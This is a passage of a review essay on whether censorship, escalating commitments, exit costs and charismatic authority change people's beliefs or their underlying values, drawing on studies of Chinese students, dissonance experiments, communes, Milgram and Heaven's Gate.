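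Access alone also did little. Only 55% of the students who received the tool without encouragement activated it, while 86% of those who won a free video-streaming account did so within a week. Regular users of the tool spent much of their time on Google, YouTube and Facebook, and fewer than 5% regularly read foreign news.

Chen and Yang think the students expected foreign newspapers to add little to what they could read at home. Fear does not seem to have been the main reason, since most of the students used the service to look at pornography even though they knew it logged their browsing. They also knew about the censorship, with fewer than 1% saying they had been unaware of it.

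The newsletters did not get students to read the *Times*, but the quizzes did, and many students kept reading it for the year after the quizzes ended. Reading rose by an average of only 3.4 minutes a week across everyone with the tool, but it rose sharply when the paper covered events that the Chinese media had left out, such as the Panama Papers. The students also came to trust foreign outlets more and Chinese ones less. When the free subscription ran out, 23% of the encouraged students paid to renew it.

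The final survey, in April 2017, drew 1,372 of the original students. Those who had received both the tool and the encouragement knew more about censored events, correctly answering almost one more question out of seven. They expected the Chinese economy to grow by 5.9% that year, 0.9 points less than other students expected, and their trust in the central government was 1.6 points lower on a scale of 0 to 10. These are all beliefs, and some became less accurate. For example, the encouraged students' forecast for the Shanghai stock index was further from the real figure than the comparison group's.

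A few answers bore more directly on values. Encouraged students were more likely to say that living in a democracy was important, and slightly more likely to say they would stand up for the weak. They were also 13.5 percentage points more likely to plan on graduate school abroad, which 21% of the other students planned to attend, but no more likely to have joined a protest. Even the answers about democracy are ambiguous. A student who had always cared about honest government might think democracy more important after learning how her own government behaved, without any change in her underlying values.

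Students might also have hidden their real opinions. At the start, Chen and Yang asked half of them directly whether they completely trusted the central government, and asked the other half using a method that concealed individual answers. The share who did not completely trust it was 69% when asked directly and 70% when answers were concealed, so there was little sign of self-censorship.

The students' situation was closer to a bubble than an echo chamber. Those who initially thought best of the government changed the most, although Chen and Yang advise caution about comparisons between subgroups. If the government had discredited foreign newspapers, these students should have changed the least. Nguyen says that exposure to missing information is enough to burst a bubble, and the results fit that. But in Beijing most students with access never looked at the missing information. They also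 learned little from each other, as having an informed roommate raised a student's chance of knowing about a censored event by only about 12 percentage points.

A high-control group may therefore not need to take away its members' phones if the members already think there is nothing worth reading. They would also have more to fear than these students, who read in private and didn't risk losing friends over it.

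### China's new textbooks

A government that writes the textbooks can choose what replaces the messages it filters out. China introduced a new politics course in its high schools between 2004 and 2010. The education ministry wanted schooling to give pupils "a correct worldview, a correct view on life, and a correct value system". *Curriculum and Ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) used the course's gradual rollout to measure its effects. A few provinces switched in the first year and others followed in later years. Each switched only for pupils just starting high school, so two students from the same town, one year apart, could have studied different books.

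In 2013 Cantoni and colleagues surveyed nearly 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University. They compared students from the same province who had started high school before and after the textbook change, and allowed for differences between the same year groups in other provinces. About 94% of the students correctly identified the cover of the textbook they should have had, which suggests that the schools switched on schedule.

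Students who had used the new books trusted officials more, thought bribery less common and considered China more democratic. They were also more sceptical of free markets and of unrestricted democracy. Most of these shifts were modest, around 10 to 20% of a standard deviation, but they were still present one to four years after the students had finished the course. The students also knew who had written the course and could read other views online.

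The government had less success with the aims that were closest to changing values. It wanted young people to identify more strongly with a nation of many ethnic groups and to care more about the environment. The new course had no clear effect on students' sense of identity. Students became slightly less willing to pay for environmental protection or to put it ahead of economic growth, though the change was too small to rule out chance. The answers about markets and democracy are harder to classify as changes in values, because a student can value self-government as much as before but have become more doubtful that voters will choose well.

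The study is weak evidence that governments can change beliefs more readily than values. It included only a few questions about identity and the environment, and the new books gave environmental issues little space. Fewer than one in five of the university's undergraduates answered the survey. The study also compared two official courses. Pupils who used the old books had spent just as many years in schools run by the same government, so any values that both courses taught would not show up as a difference between the two groups.

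## Escalating commitment and the cost of leaving

Few groups ask people they have just met for their savings, and few people would agree. A nurse might start by spending an evening serving soup at a group's free kitchen. A month later she is giving the group her weekends. In the spring she goes through a hard initiation and confesses her faults in front of forty people. Within two years she has handed over her savings, quit her hospital job and moved with her daughter into the group's house.

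A member's relatives may take each new commitment as a sign that her values have changed, and they may be right. She may look at what she has done and conclude that she is the sort of person who does such things. She may also feel cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding inconsistent thoughts or acting against one's own views, because she has given up so much for something doubtful. She may relieve it by deciding that the sacrifice was worth it. But she may also have stopped believing long ago and stay because she would lose too much by leaving, in which case her circumstances have changed more than her values.

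### Small requests

In 1966 the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published two experiments on what they called the foot-in-the-door technique. In one, a caller asked women in Palo Alto, California, eight questions about the soap they used. Three days later he asked whether five or six men could spend two hours going through their cupboards and listing every household product. Of the women who had answered the questions, 53% agreed, compared with 22% of women who had received no earlier call.

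In the other experiment, a stranger asked householders to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on their front lawn. Of those who had not been approached before, 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those who had accepted a three-inch sign about safe driving two weeks earlier. Among people who had instead signed a petition to keep California beautiful, 47% agreed, although the topic, the task and the person asking had all changed. Freedman and Fraser suggested that someone who agrees once may come to see himself as "the kind of person who does this sort of thing".

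Later studies found a much weaker effect. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon (1984), in *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, combined the experiments published by then and got an average correlation of 0.17, even under the best conditions. If half of people agreed to the large request overall, about 58% would agree after a small request and 42% without one. The technique worked only for causes that benefit others. Making the first request more demanding did not strengthen the effect, although the self-image explanation implies that it should.

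Some direct evidence still supports that explanation. Burger and Caldwell (2003), in *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect*, paid some people a dollar to sign a petition about homelessness. The paid signers were less likely than unpaid ones to see themselves as altruistic, and two days later fewer of them agreed to work on a food drive. Burger's earlier review, *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* (1999), concluded that self-image is one of several influences, along with conformity and the wish to be consistent.

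Self-image plausibly explains why the nurse kept coming for the first few weekends. She would have lost nothing by stopping, and serving soup conflicts with none of her beliefs, so she had no discomfort to relieve. But she may simply like the people. The experiments also tested only whether someone agreed to one more favour, days or weeks later, and not whether they would agree to a long series of growing requests, which is how a high-control group would use the technique.

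Some groups also get people to agree before telling them everything the commitment involves. Salesmen call this low-balling. Burger and Caputo (2015) combined the published experiments on it and found that it reliably increases compliance, especially when people agree in public and the request then becomes only slightly more demanding. Chris Edwards's weekend at Boonville turned into seven months with the Moonies in much this way.

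### Hard initiations

Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills reported in 1959 that an unpleasant initiation, like the nurse's, can make people like a group more. They recruited 63 college women for a discussion group on the psychology of sex. To get in, a third of them had to read obscene words and explicit passages aloud to a male experimenter, a third read milder words, and the rest read nothing. All of them then listened through headphones to a deliberately dull recording about the sexual behaviour of animals, which they thought was a live meeting of the group. The women who had taken the embarrassing test rated the discussion and the people in it about 14% higher than those who had taken the mild one.

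Aronson and Mills explained this as effort justification, a form of dissonance reduction. A woman who has embarrassed herself to join a boring group can't undo the embarrassment, but she can decide that the group is interesting. The women could easily have walked away, so difficulty leaving doesn't explain the result. Relief at having passed the test might explain it, or a hope that later meetings would be more like the test. Harold Gerard and Grover Mathewson dealt with some of these alternatives in 1966 by using electric shocks in place of obscene words. Strong shocks made women like a dull discussion more if the shocks were required to join the group, but not if they were part of an unrelated experiment.

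These were small experiments about a group the women had known for minutes. Evidence from real groups is less favourable. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary that draws on research outside psychology, cites studies that followed fraternity members over time and found that hazing did not predict greater solidarity, and studies of military conscription in which people forced to serve did not come to justify the institution. The conscripts are the weaker counterexample because, unlike fraternity pledges, they had no choice, and most versions of dissonance theory predict little change in people who had no choice.

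### The 2024 replication

Psychologists have tested the role of choice mostly through induced compliance, where they get people to argue against their own views and then measure whether those views have changed. According to the standard theory, a student who was free to refuse has no excuse for what she wrote, so she feels more dissonance and changes her mind more than a student who was ordered to write it.

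*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of this paradigm so far. The researchers recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries and included 3,822 in the main analysis. At most sites, two groups of students wrote arguments for raising their own tuition fees. Experimenters reminded one of these groups that taking part was voluntary and simply told the other to begin. A third group wrote about other policies the university might consider.

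Students rated their support for the fee increase from 1 to 9, where 9 meant full support. Those who had chosen to write in favour of it averaged 2.60 afterwards, and those who had followed instructions averaged 2.66. Choice therefore made no difference, although the students who had been reminded that they had a choice did feel freer to refuse. Students who wrote about other policies averaged 2.14, so arguing for higher fees raised support by about half a point but left students firmly opposed.

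The cause of that half point is unclear. Students who argued for the increase felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than those who wrote about something else, as dissonance theory predicts. But the most uncomfortable among them ended up the least favourable to the increase, which is the reverse of what should happen if people change their minds to relieve discomfort. This does not rule out dissonance, because strong opponents of higher fees may have been both the most uncomfortable and the hardest to move. Vaidis and colleagues also could not rule out that the students had simply found some of their own arguments convincing.

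The psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones objected that students in the low-choice group had rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, so both groups may have felt free enough to experience dissonance. Other critics reanalysed the data and found that students who felt freer changed their views more. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) replied for the replication team in *When Replication Fails*. They said that low-choice groups in nine earlier studies had reported even more perceived choice, and that researchers had counted those studies as support for the theory. They added that a student with strong views might both feel less free to write the essay and be less willing to change, which would produce the same correlation without dissonance.

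Sleegers and colleagues do not think they have disproved dissonance theory, since they tested only one method. But the hundred or so earlier induced-compliance studies they list are discouraging. Most had fewer than 20 people per condition, and the researchers preregistered none of them, meaning they did not commit to an analysis plan in advance. The experiment that Vaidis and colleagues modeled theirs on had ten people per condition and reported an effect several times larger than is usual in social psychology.

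The most useful result for the nurse is that arguing for a position moved people toward it, whether or not they had chosen to argue for it. A group that has her recite its doctrine to newcomers every week may shift her beliefs a little, even if she is only doing as she is told. Nobody knows whether the effect would add up over hundreds of repetitions.

### *When Prophecy Fails*

The best-known evidence that people cling harder to a belief after sacrificing for it comes from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. The book predicts that when events plainly refute a belief, believers will keep their faith and recruit more eagerly if five conditions are met: they are deeply convinced, they have taken steps that are hard to undo, the belief is specific enough for events to refute it, the refutation is undeniable, and they have other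 believers around them.

Dorothy Martin, a housewife in Oak Park, near Chicago, seemed to offer a test. She believed that beings from other planets sent messages through her hand as she wrote. According to these messages, a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and flying saucers would collect her followers beforehand. Her main followers were Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State's student health centre, and his wife Lillian. Shortly before the flood was due, Charles lost his job for pressing his beliefs on students. The researchers had read about Martin in a newspaper and joined the group with several paid observers, all pretending to believe.

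On the night of 20 December the group waited at Martin's house. They had removed all the metal from their clothes and practised a password, "I left my hat at home". Nobody came for them. Early in the morning Martin received a new message saying the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had turned reporters away for days now telephoned the newspapers. On Christmas Eve they sang carols in the street and waited again for a spaceship. According to the book, the committed members who had been together that night kept their faith and began seeking converts, while most followers who had waited alone in Michigan gave it up. Festinger and his colleagues suggested that the same process might help explain how Christianity spread after the crucifixion.

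In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar, compared this account with the researchers' notes, some of them in a recently unsealed box of Festinger's papers. Kelly found that the group had been recruiting for months. In April 1954 Martin had written down messages telling her to spread the news. *When Prophecy Fails* says that Laughead sent a letter to more than fifty editors and publishers and that apparently none printed it, but Kelly found it in the September issue of a magazine called *Roundhouse*. In notes made before the flood date, Festinger and Schachter describe members "working, pounding, and forcing" to persuade five teenage boys that they were among the elect.

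The book also treats similar events differently depending on when they happened. In early December, Martin spent over an hour explaining her beliefs to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot, and the book counts this as part of a period with little recruiting. On 18 December, after the saucers had first failed to arrive as predicted, she talked to an Air Force sergeant for an hour and a half, and the book presents this as an example of the new zeal.

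The researchers also helped to cause what they reported. The group believed that Riecken, whom they called Brother Henry, had spiritual authority, and he encouraged them. After the saucers failed to arrive, Martin produced a first message to explain why. Riecken mocked the message and walked out, and Laughead followed him. When Riecken asked for help with his doubts, Laughead spoke about everything he had given up. He said he had "cut every bridge" and added, "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken went back inside and announced that his own doubts were gone. Martin, who had been in tears, brightened and began writing the message about the cancelled flood. Another observer, Elizabeth Williams, had entered the group with an invented dream about a flood, which Martin took as independent confirmation. Williams later faked messages from space.

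The group then fell apart. In 1955 Martin told the editor of a flying-saucer magazine that she "really didn't expect to be picked up physically", and Laughead suggested that their spirits might have been lifted. Martin later taught as Sister Thedra. Kelly found no defence of the prophecy or the Christmas message in the 24 volumes of her teachings that her later followers published. Festinger's own accounts also conflict. The 1956 book counts only eight heavily committed people among the 33 who attended meetings in Michigan, but a year later he wrote of 25 to 30 people who believed completely.

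Kelly concludes that every major claim in the book is false and that the authors knew it. He is convincing about the earlier recruiting and the interference, because much of his evidence comes from the researchers themselves. His case that belief collapsed is weaker. The members held to the Christmas message for at least several days. Martin then fled because she was threatened with a mental hospital, and the Laugheads were fighting to keep custody of their children, so the group might have broken up even if everyone had kept believing. Martin and the Laugheads also continued to believe in messages from space. Kelly does not count this, because the failed prophecy was a more specific belief. But people who decide that the rescue was spiritual can keep the larger belief while giving up the part that failed, which is one way of reducing dissonance.

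The historian Aaron Gulyas makes a similar point in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*. He accepts that the study had ethical problems, but thinks Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin and the Laugheads became more committed after the prophecy failed. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* pointed out that if Kelly is right, Festinger and his colleagues responded to their own failed prediction by reinterpreting the evidence and winning converts. Ambition would explain this behaviour as well as their theory does.

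Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones argue in *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026) that the theory never depended on Martin's group. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) did not claim that belief always intensifies or that the effect lasts forever, and psychologists have since tested the theory in thousands of experiments. In one of these, Daniel Batson gave young Christians an article denying that Jesus was the son of God (1975). Those who believed the article later expressed stronger faith in his divinity. But the participants decided for themselves whether to believe it, so those who did may have differed from the rest to begin with. The Harmon-Joneses are right that one bad case study does not refute a theory, but the number of other experiments is not very reassuring if many were as small as the induced-compliance studies.

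Other failed prophecies have not produced the burst of recruiting that the book describes either. In 1962 Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden reported on Pentecostals who had spent 42 days in underground shelters waiting for a nuclear disaster. They came out with their faith largely intact, having decided that God was testing them, but they did not try to convert anyone. Kelly also cites a study of a Baha'i group whose size, conviction and enthusiasm declined after a failed prediction, and two studies that found Jehovah's Witnesses recruited less after their own predictions failed.

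Many scholars of religion have said that groups usually survive a failed prophecy. Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, argues that these scholars mostly studied groups that survived, because a group that collapses leaves little to study. He finds that even in the published cases, the group most often ended. Groups that took their prediction from a widely accepted authority such as the Bible did better than those that relied on a leader's private revelations. When a prediction based on the Bible fails, believers can blame their calculations and still trust the Bible.

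### When staying pays

Laughead's remark that he could not afford to doubt sounds like dissonance, and Riecken took it that way. It might also have been fairly accurate, depending on what he still had to lose. He had already lost his job, and doubting would not bring it back. Economists call such a loss a sunk cost. An exit cost is a loss that a person can still avoid by staying. If Laughead had given up the prophecy, he would have lost his remaining friends and had to admit to the newspapers that they had been right to laugh at him.

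The difference matters for the nurse once she has stopped believing. Let S be the value to her of the life she would have if she stayed, including the strain of pretending. Let O be the value of life outside once she has settled there, and C the exit cost, everything she would lose on the way. She does better to stay if

S > O − C, or equivalently C > O − S.

Suppose she values life outside at 100 and life inside at 60, a difference of 40. She counts having to find a home and a job as a loss of 15, and losing every friend she has made in the group as another 15. C is then 30, which is less than 40, so she should go. If the group would also fight her for custody of her daughter, and she counts that risk as another 25, C rises to 55 and she should stay, even though her opinion of the doctrine hasn't changed.

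The savings she handed over do not appear in the inequality. She has lost them whether she stays or leaves, so the amount cancels from both sides, whether it was 10 or 50. If she stays because leaving would mean she had wasted the money, she is making the sunk-cost mistake, and dissonance would be a natural explanation. But the gift may also have raised her exit cost. With no savings she can't pay a deposit on a flat, so part of the 15 for a home and a job results from the gift. An observer who sees her stay after giving away everything can't tell which of these is the reason.

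A little remaining belief can also be enough to keep her in the group. If she thinks the doctrine is true with probability p, and that she would then lose something worth D by leaving, she should stay when C + pD > O − S. With C at 30, a 1% chance of losing a salvation that she values at 2,000 adds 20, which is enough to make staying the better choice. A group that teaches its members to fear hell therefore raises the exit cost even for people who have nearly stopped believing.

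One way to tell these explanations apart is to make leaving easier and see who goes. The Harmony Society, a celibate German Protestant commune in Pennsylvania, is a rough example. Members gave it their property, and in 1818 they burned the book that recorded who had given what, which made it harder for anyone to reclaim a share. In 1832 about a third of them left together under a rival prophet who called himself Count de Leon, and the Society paid them $105,000. With company and some money, leaving was far easier for them than for someone leaving alone. But they also had a new leader to follow, so the payment may not have been the reason they left.

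The difficulty of leaving can still lead to a real change of values. A member who stays for her daughter's sake has to talk like a believer at every meal, and may have to defend the doctrine to newcomers. In the replication, students' attitudes shifted by half a point after they spent five minutes arguing for a view they didn't hold.

### What kept communes together

In *Commitment and Community* (1972), the sociologist Rosabeth Kanter compared thirty American utopian communities founded between 1780 and 1860. She counted the nine that lasted at least 25 years as successful. These nine, which included the Shakers and the Harmony Society, were more likely than the others to require members to give up alcohol or fine clothes, sign over their property, and limit contact with outsiders. All nine had at some time practised either celibacy or free love, both of which discouraged couples from putting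 each other before the community. Far fewer of the short-lived communities had done so.

Kanter thought that such demands create commitment, partly because people value what they have made sacrifices for. Her evidence does not establish this, because she measured how long communities lasted, which depends on money, land and leadership as well as on how members felt. A community that lasts longer also has more time to adopt strict rules. And members who have signed over their farms may stay because they cannot afford to leave.

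In 2003, the anthropologist Richard Sosis and his colleague Eric Bressler tested a different explanation using records of 83 American communes, most of them from the nineteenth century. Their theory was that demanding requirements signal commitment. Anyone can claim to be devoted, but a person who only wants free meals is unlikely to accept celibacy and a ban on coffee. Suppose a committed applicant values membership at 50 and a half-hearted one at 20. A requirement that each sees as a burden of 30 will deter only the half-hearted applicant. The members who remain can trust one another to do their share of the work.

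Religious communes that made more demands lasted longer, but among secular communes the number of demands made no clear difference. Simple screening doesn't easily explain this, since a ban on coffee should deter freeloaders from a secular commune as well as a religious one. Effort justification doesn't easily explain it either, because a socialist who gives up coffee makes the same sacrifice as a Shaker. Sosis and Bressler suggested that demands work better when members regard them as sacred and so don't keep asking whether they are worth it. However, the communes were not assigned their rules at random, and the religious ones may have differed in other ways, such as having members who had known one another in the same church for years.

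Screening can continue after people join. Each new demand gives the less committed another reason to leave, so a group can become more devoted on average even if no individual member does. Someone who interviewed the nurse's housemates after five years would find forty people who had all given up a great deal and all seemed certain. Without knowing how many others had left, the interviewer could easily conclude that the sacrifices had produced the certainty.

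Children provide a better test, because they do not choose to join. The Shakers took in many orphans and children of poor families, who grew up with the same discipline, plain clothes and separation from the world as the adults. Most left when they were old enough to decide, which suggests that the adults' devotion owed a good deal to having chosen the life. The Amish also make heavy demands, but the large majority of their children stay. Unlike the Shakers, however, the Amish can marry, and a young person who leaves may leave behind her parents, siblings and everyone else she knows. Many of the Shakers' orphans had no family there to lose.

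## Charismatic authority

The Shakers were celibate because of Ann Lee, an illiterate mill worker from Manchester. Around 1770 she told a small group of worshippers that God had shown her sex was the root of human sin, and the married couples among them stopped sleeping together. They probably would not have accepted the same message from another mill worker.

The German sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, distinguishes charismatic authority from legal authority, which people hold under accepted rules, and traditional authority, which rests on old custom. For Weber, a person has charisma when followers treat him as having superhuman or at least exceptional powers. Weber did not ask whether the powers were real. He listed Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, as an example while allowing that Smith might have been a deliberate swindler. *Charisma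 disenchanted* (2013) argues from a close reading of Weber that charisma owes more to the followers' recognition than to the leader's magnetism.

Followers think of recognising the leader as a duty rather than a favour, so they consider anyone who withholds recognition to be at fault. But Weber also thought they would probably withdraw it from a leader who went a long time without success, especially if they gained nothing from following him. Even Chinese emperors, who inherited their charisma, had to do public penance after floods and droughts.

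### Approval as evidence

A traditional chief has to respect tradition, and his people can quote it against him. A charismatic leader can announce new duties, and Weber's formula for this is "It is written . . . , but I say unto you". His followers accept them because they come from him.

Suppose a follower thinks there is a 5% chance that it is right to let other members raise her children. Her leader then says it is. She is certain he has special insight, by which she means that he approves 99% of right acts and only 1% of wrong ones. Out of 2,000 proposals that seemed as doubtful as this one, 100 would be right, and he would approve 99 of them. He would also approve 19 of the 1,900 wrong ones. So 99 of the 118 he approved would be right, and her confidence should rise from 5% to 84%, even though he has given her no argument. If he reverses himself next year, she can change her mind again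 in the same way.

The result depends on how certain the member is of the leader's insight. If she allows a 10% chance that his approval is no better than a coin toss, her confidence in the act rises only to 46%, and her confidence in his insight falls from 90% to about 52%. A shocking demand should therefore damage a leader's credibility much more than a milder one. If she already thought the act 40% likely to be right, she would end up 91% sure of it and still 88% sure of his insight. A leader can escalate his demands a long way in steps of that size, particularly if members consider it a sin to doubt him.

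This follower has always wanted to do right but has changed her mind about what is right, so her case is close to Nguyen's application capture. She may also want the leader's approval for its own sake, a motive that some researchers would like to build into brain-like AGI. After years of praise for an act, she might come to value the act itself.

A person can obey an order without sharing the values behind it. A clerk may stamp a deportation order he considers unjust because he needs his salary. Weber counts this as obedience too, since his definition leaves out what the person thinks of the command. But the clerk will probably stop when he changes jobs. A follower whose values have changed may carry on after the leader has gone, apply his teaching to cases he never mentioned, and feel guilty when she falls short, as Jane Darrow did in Canada.

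Field studies have trouble distinguishing people changed by a charismatic leader from people who were already looking for one. Zablocki (1980), in *Alienation and charisma*, studied 120 American communes and treated charisma as a property of a whole group's relationships, in which members partly merge into a collective self. But people chose which commune to join, so those who joined one with a charismatic leader may already have wanted such a leader. Comparing communes with and without charismatic leaders therefore can't establish that the leaders changed anyone.

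### Milgram's experiments

In a laboratory, researchers can choose who acts as the authority. In Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s, an experimenter told each volunteer to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer in a memory test, with the shocks rising from 15 to 450 volts. The shocks were fake and the other man was working for Milgram. Haslam and Reicher (2012), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, point out that the famous result, in which 65% of volunteers went to 450 volts, comes from one of about 30 variants. In the others the figure ranged from 0% to nearly 100%, and overall most volunteers stopped early.

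Milgram thought that obedient volunteers had entered an "agentic state", in which they saw themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes and did not feel fully responsible. Haslam and Reicher think the volunteers continued because they identified with science and believed the experiment was worthwhile. When volunteers hesitated, the experimenter gave one of several prepared replies. Volunteers tended to continue if he said the experiment required it, but typically refused if he told them they had no choice. Afterwards, one volunteer wrote that he was happy to have been of service.

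Grzyb and Dolinski (2025) defend Milgram's explanation in *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*. They note that the experimenter had promised volunteers they could leave at any time, so volunteers who were then told they had no choice may have been angry that the promise was broken. They also cite a recent experiment in which people obeyed just as much when they thought they were helping with a commercial marketing test. Another analysis they cite suggests that many volunteers were afraid of a confrontation. An average of 11% went to the end in variants where they could stop without openly defying the experimenter, compared with 55% in variants where stopping required open defiance.

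The main statistical evidence for Haslam and Reicher's reading is indirect. Observers read descriptions of the variants of Milgram's experiment and estimated how strongly each would make a volunteer identify with the experimenter. Their estimates correlated with actual obedience, but *Shock Treatment* acknowledges that they were made after the fact and that Milgram never measured identification. *Engaged followership and toxic science* adds four online studies in which people's willingness to follow harmful instructions depended partly on how they saw the cause. Those participants were anonymous and had no experimenter in the room. Identification and embarrassment probably each explain part of the obedience in Milgram's laboratory.

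Neither explanation requires anyone's values to have changed. Most volunteers probably thought well of science before they arrived, and many were visibly distressed at hurting someone. For an hour, the experimenter got them to put one thing they cared about ahead of another. He was also a stranger backed by a university, so in Weber's terms his authority was closer to legal than to charismatic.

### Brain scans and actors

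Uffe Schjoedt and colleagues came closer to testing charisma in Weber's sense in *The Power of Charisma* (2011). They scanned the brains of about 20 Christians who believed in healing prayer, and a similar number of secular people, as the participants listened to recorded prayers. The researchers told them that some speakers were non-Christians, some were ordinary Christians and some were Christians with healing powers, though none of the speakers was known as a healer.

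When the Christians listened to the supposed healers, activity fell in parts of the prefrontal cortex that help people monitor and control their thinking. Those whose activity fell most later rated the speakers as more charismatic and reported a stronger sense of God's presence. The healers differed from the other speakers only in how the researchers had described them, so the result fits Weber's view that charisma depends on recognition.

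A 2026 review, *The Neuroscience of Religious and Spiritual Practices*, describes the fall in brain activity as a "suspension of critical evaluation". The scans can't establish this, because the same brain regions are active in many tasks. The believers may have stopped checking what they heard, or they may have relaxed into a familiar and welcome prayer. A prayer also contains few claims to check. The groups were small, and nobody tested whether the believers would accept a falsehood from a healer that they would reject from someone else.

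*The effect of charismatic leaders on followers’ memory* (Engelbert, van Elk and colleagues, 2023) tested people's behaviour using videos of actors giving a speech in either a charismatic or a neutral style. In one experiment, 100 people were no worse at spotting false information from a charismatic speaker, though they remembered less of what the speaker had told them. In another, 140 people were no more persuaded by the charismatic style than by the neutral one. In later studies summarised by VU Amsterdam, people spent longer reading a charismatic leader's messages, especially when the content conflicted with the leader's environmental mission, which is hard to reconcile with a general shutdown of scrutiny. The experiments with actors suggest that a charismatic speaking style alone doesn't make people less critical, but they leave Weber's version of charisma largely untested, because the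 actors were strangers whom viewers had no reason to credit with special insight.

### Bounded choice at Heaven's Gate

Bonnie Nettles, a nurse, and Marshall Applewhite, a former music professor, met in Houston in the early 1970s and came to believe they were two messengers foretold in the Book of Revelation. They taught that a spaceship would take them and their followers to the "Next Level", a physical heaven, and that this was the only way to escape death and reincarnation. Lalich (2004), in *Using the Bounded Choice Model as an Analytical Tool*, reports that their first four public meetings brought in more than 100 people. Many were already searching for a religion, and most were at an unsettled point in their lives, such as the end of college or the recent loss of someone close to them.

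In April 1976 the two leaders gathered their followers at a campground in Wyoming and imposed strict rules. At least half soon left. The rest had to report to a central post every twelve minutes in case the leaders needed something, and they learned to ask what their "Older Member" would want before doing anything. The group even prescribed the diameter of breakfast pancakes. It treated human feelings as obstacles and called the body a "vehicle".

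At first followers expected their bodies to change into Next Level bodies while they were still alive. Then Nettles died of cancer in 1985, and her body had not changed. Applewhite taught that she had left her body, or "vehicle", behind and gone ahead. By 1994 the group was warning on posters that everyone might have to shed their bodies. In March 1997 Applewhite and 38 followers killed themselves in a mansion near San Diego, apparently expecting to wake up on a spacecraft. They had taken the Hale-Bopp comet as the sign that it was time to leave.

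Janja Lalich, a sociologist and former member of a radical left-wing party that she now classes as a cult, calls the followers' position "bounded choice". She builds on the economist Herbert Simon's argument that people choose as sensibly as they can with limited information and a limited view of their options. In her theory, four parts of a group's life narrow that view: an emotional bond with the leader, a belief system that explains everything and sets out the exact steps to salvation, written and unwritten rules for daily life, and constant example and pressure from other members. These parts reinforce one another until a member can no longer imagine life outside the group.

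A follower in 1997 believed that civilisation was about to be "spaded under", that only Applewhite could get her to the Next Level, and that he was leaving now. She also believed that she had never been human and belonged to a crew waiting to go home. To her, staying behind meant losing her salvation and her family of twenty years, and going against what she thought she was. Applewhite told the camera, "It is suicide not to leave", and one follower wrote that once he had gone there would be no reason to stay "a moment longer". An outsider would say that a follower could have gone home or let Applewhite die without her.

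The leaders rarely needed to give orders. They would say what they were going to do and tell followers to decide for themselves, although everyone knew which decision the leaders wanted. A follower could therefore feel that the choice was her own, unlike most of Milgram's volunteers, who argued and sweated at the switches.

Lalich concludes that a truly devoted member has no choices except those the group's reality allows. This is too strong for members in general, because people left Heaven's Gate throughout its history. If the claim covers only the truly devoted, it needs a way to identify them besides the fact that they stayed. The departures also mean that the 38 followers who died with Applewhite were the most committed remnant of a much larger group. Lalich also relied partly on farewell videos and written statements that the group produced for the public, where members were unlikely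 to express doubt.

Two later deaths support her emphasis on belief. By March 1997, Wayne Cooke and Charles Humphrey had left the group, and nobody was checking on them every twelve minutes. Both still killed themselves within a year, hoping to rejoin the others.

It is harder to say whether the followers' values changed. They could have said that they had always wanted to reach the Next Level and had only learned more about how to get there, which would mean Applewhite changed their beliefs but not their values. But many had arrived with children, friends or political causes that mattered to them, and by the end they described human life as barbaric and were glad to be rid of it. That contempt looks like a new value, even if it began as a belief about spaceships. It developed over about twenty years, in steps that each required only a little more of them than the last.

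### Groups without a living prophet

The Shakers kept growing for decades after their leader, Ann Lee, died in 1784. Weber explained such cases by the "routinization" of charisma, in which followers transfer their recognition from the founder to an heir or an office. The new leader does not need to be remarkable if members believe that God speaks through whoever holds the post.

A successor can even use the authority of his office to reverse the founder's teaching. Joseph Smith had introduced plural marriage to the Mormons, and some of them later went to prison for it. In 1890 Wilford Woodruff, the church's fourth president, advised them not to enter any more such marriages, and a church conference voted to accept this. Most members eventually complied, but some went on marrying in secret, and breakaway groups still practise polygamy. Woodruff had far less of a personal following than Smith,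 so much of his influence evidently came from his office. But the federal government was also seizing the church's property, which gave members a strong practical reason to agree.

Some groups have no prophet. Rubin (2020), in *“Group Held Values” as Legitimate Domination*, studied a modern intentional community, whose members live together by shared principles, and argued that the values themselves held authority there, a type of authority he considers missing from Weber's list. Lalich and McLaren, in *Transcendent belief system*, similarly argue that a cult's beliefs usually do more than its leader to attract people and keep them loyal.

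A living prophet may matter most when a group changes direction. The Amish closely control dress, technology and marriage, and shun baptised members who break the rules, but they do so to preserve a way of life their great-grandparents would recognise. If an Amish bishop announced that everyone should leave their bodies, his congregation could cite scripture and custom against him.

Members of a group can lead one another to new beliefs even without a prophet or a settled tradition. The Pizzagate forum had no single leader, and its members built up their story about the restaurant by treating each other's posts as discoveries.

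## Argument inside a closed group

People who lean the same way on a question usually lean further that way after discussing it with one another. Psychologists call this group polarisation. It can happen without a leader, a threat or a lie, so it may help explain how sincere people could end up with values that none of them held at the start.

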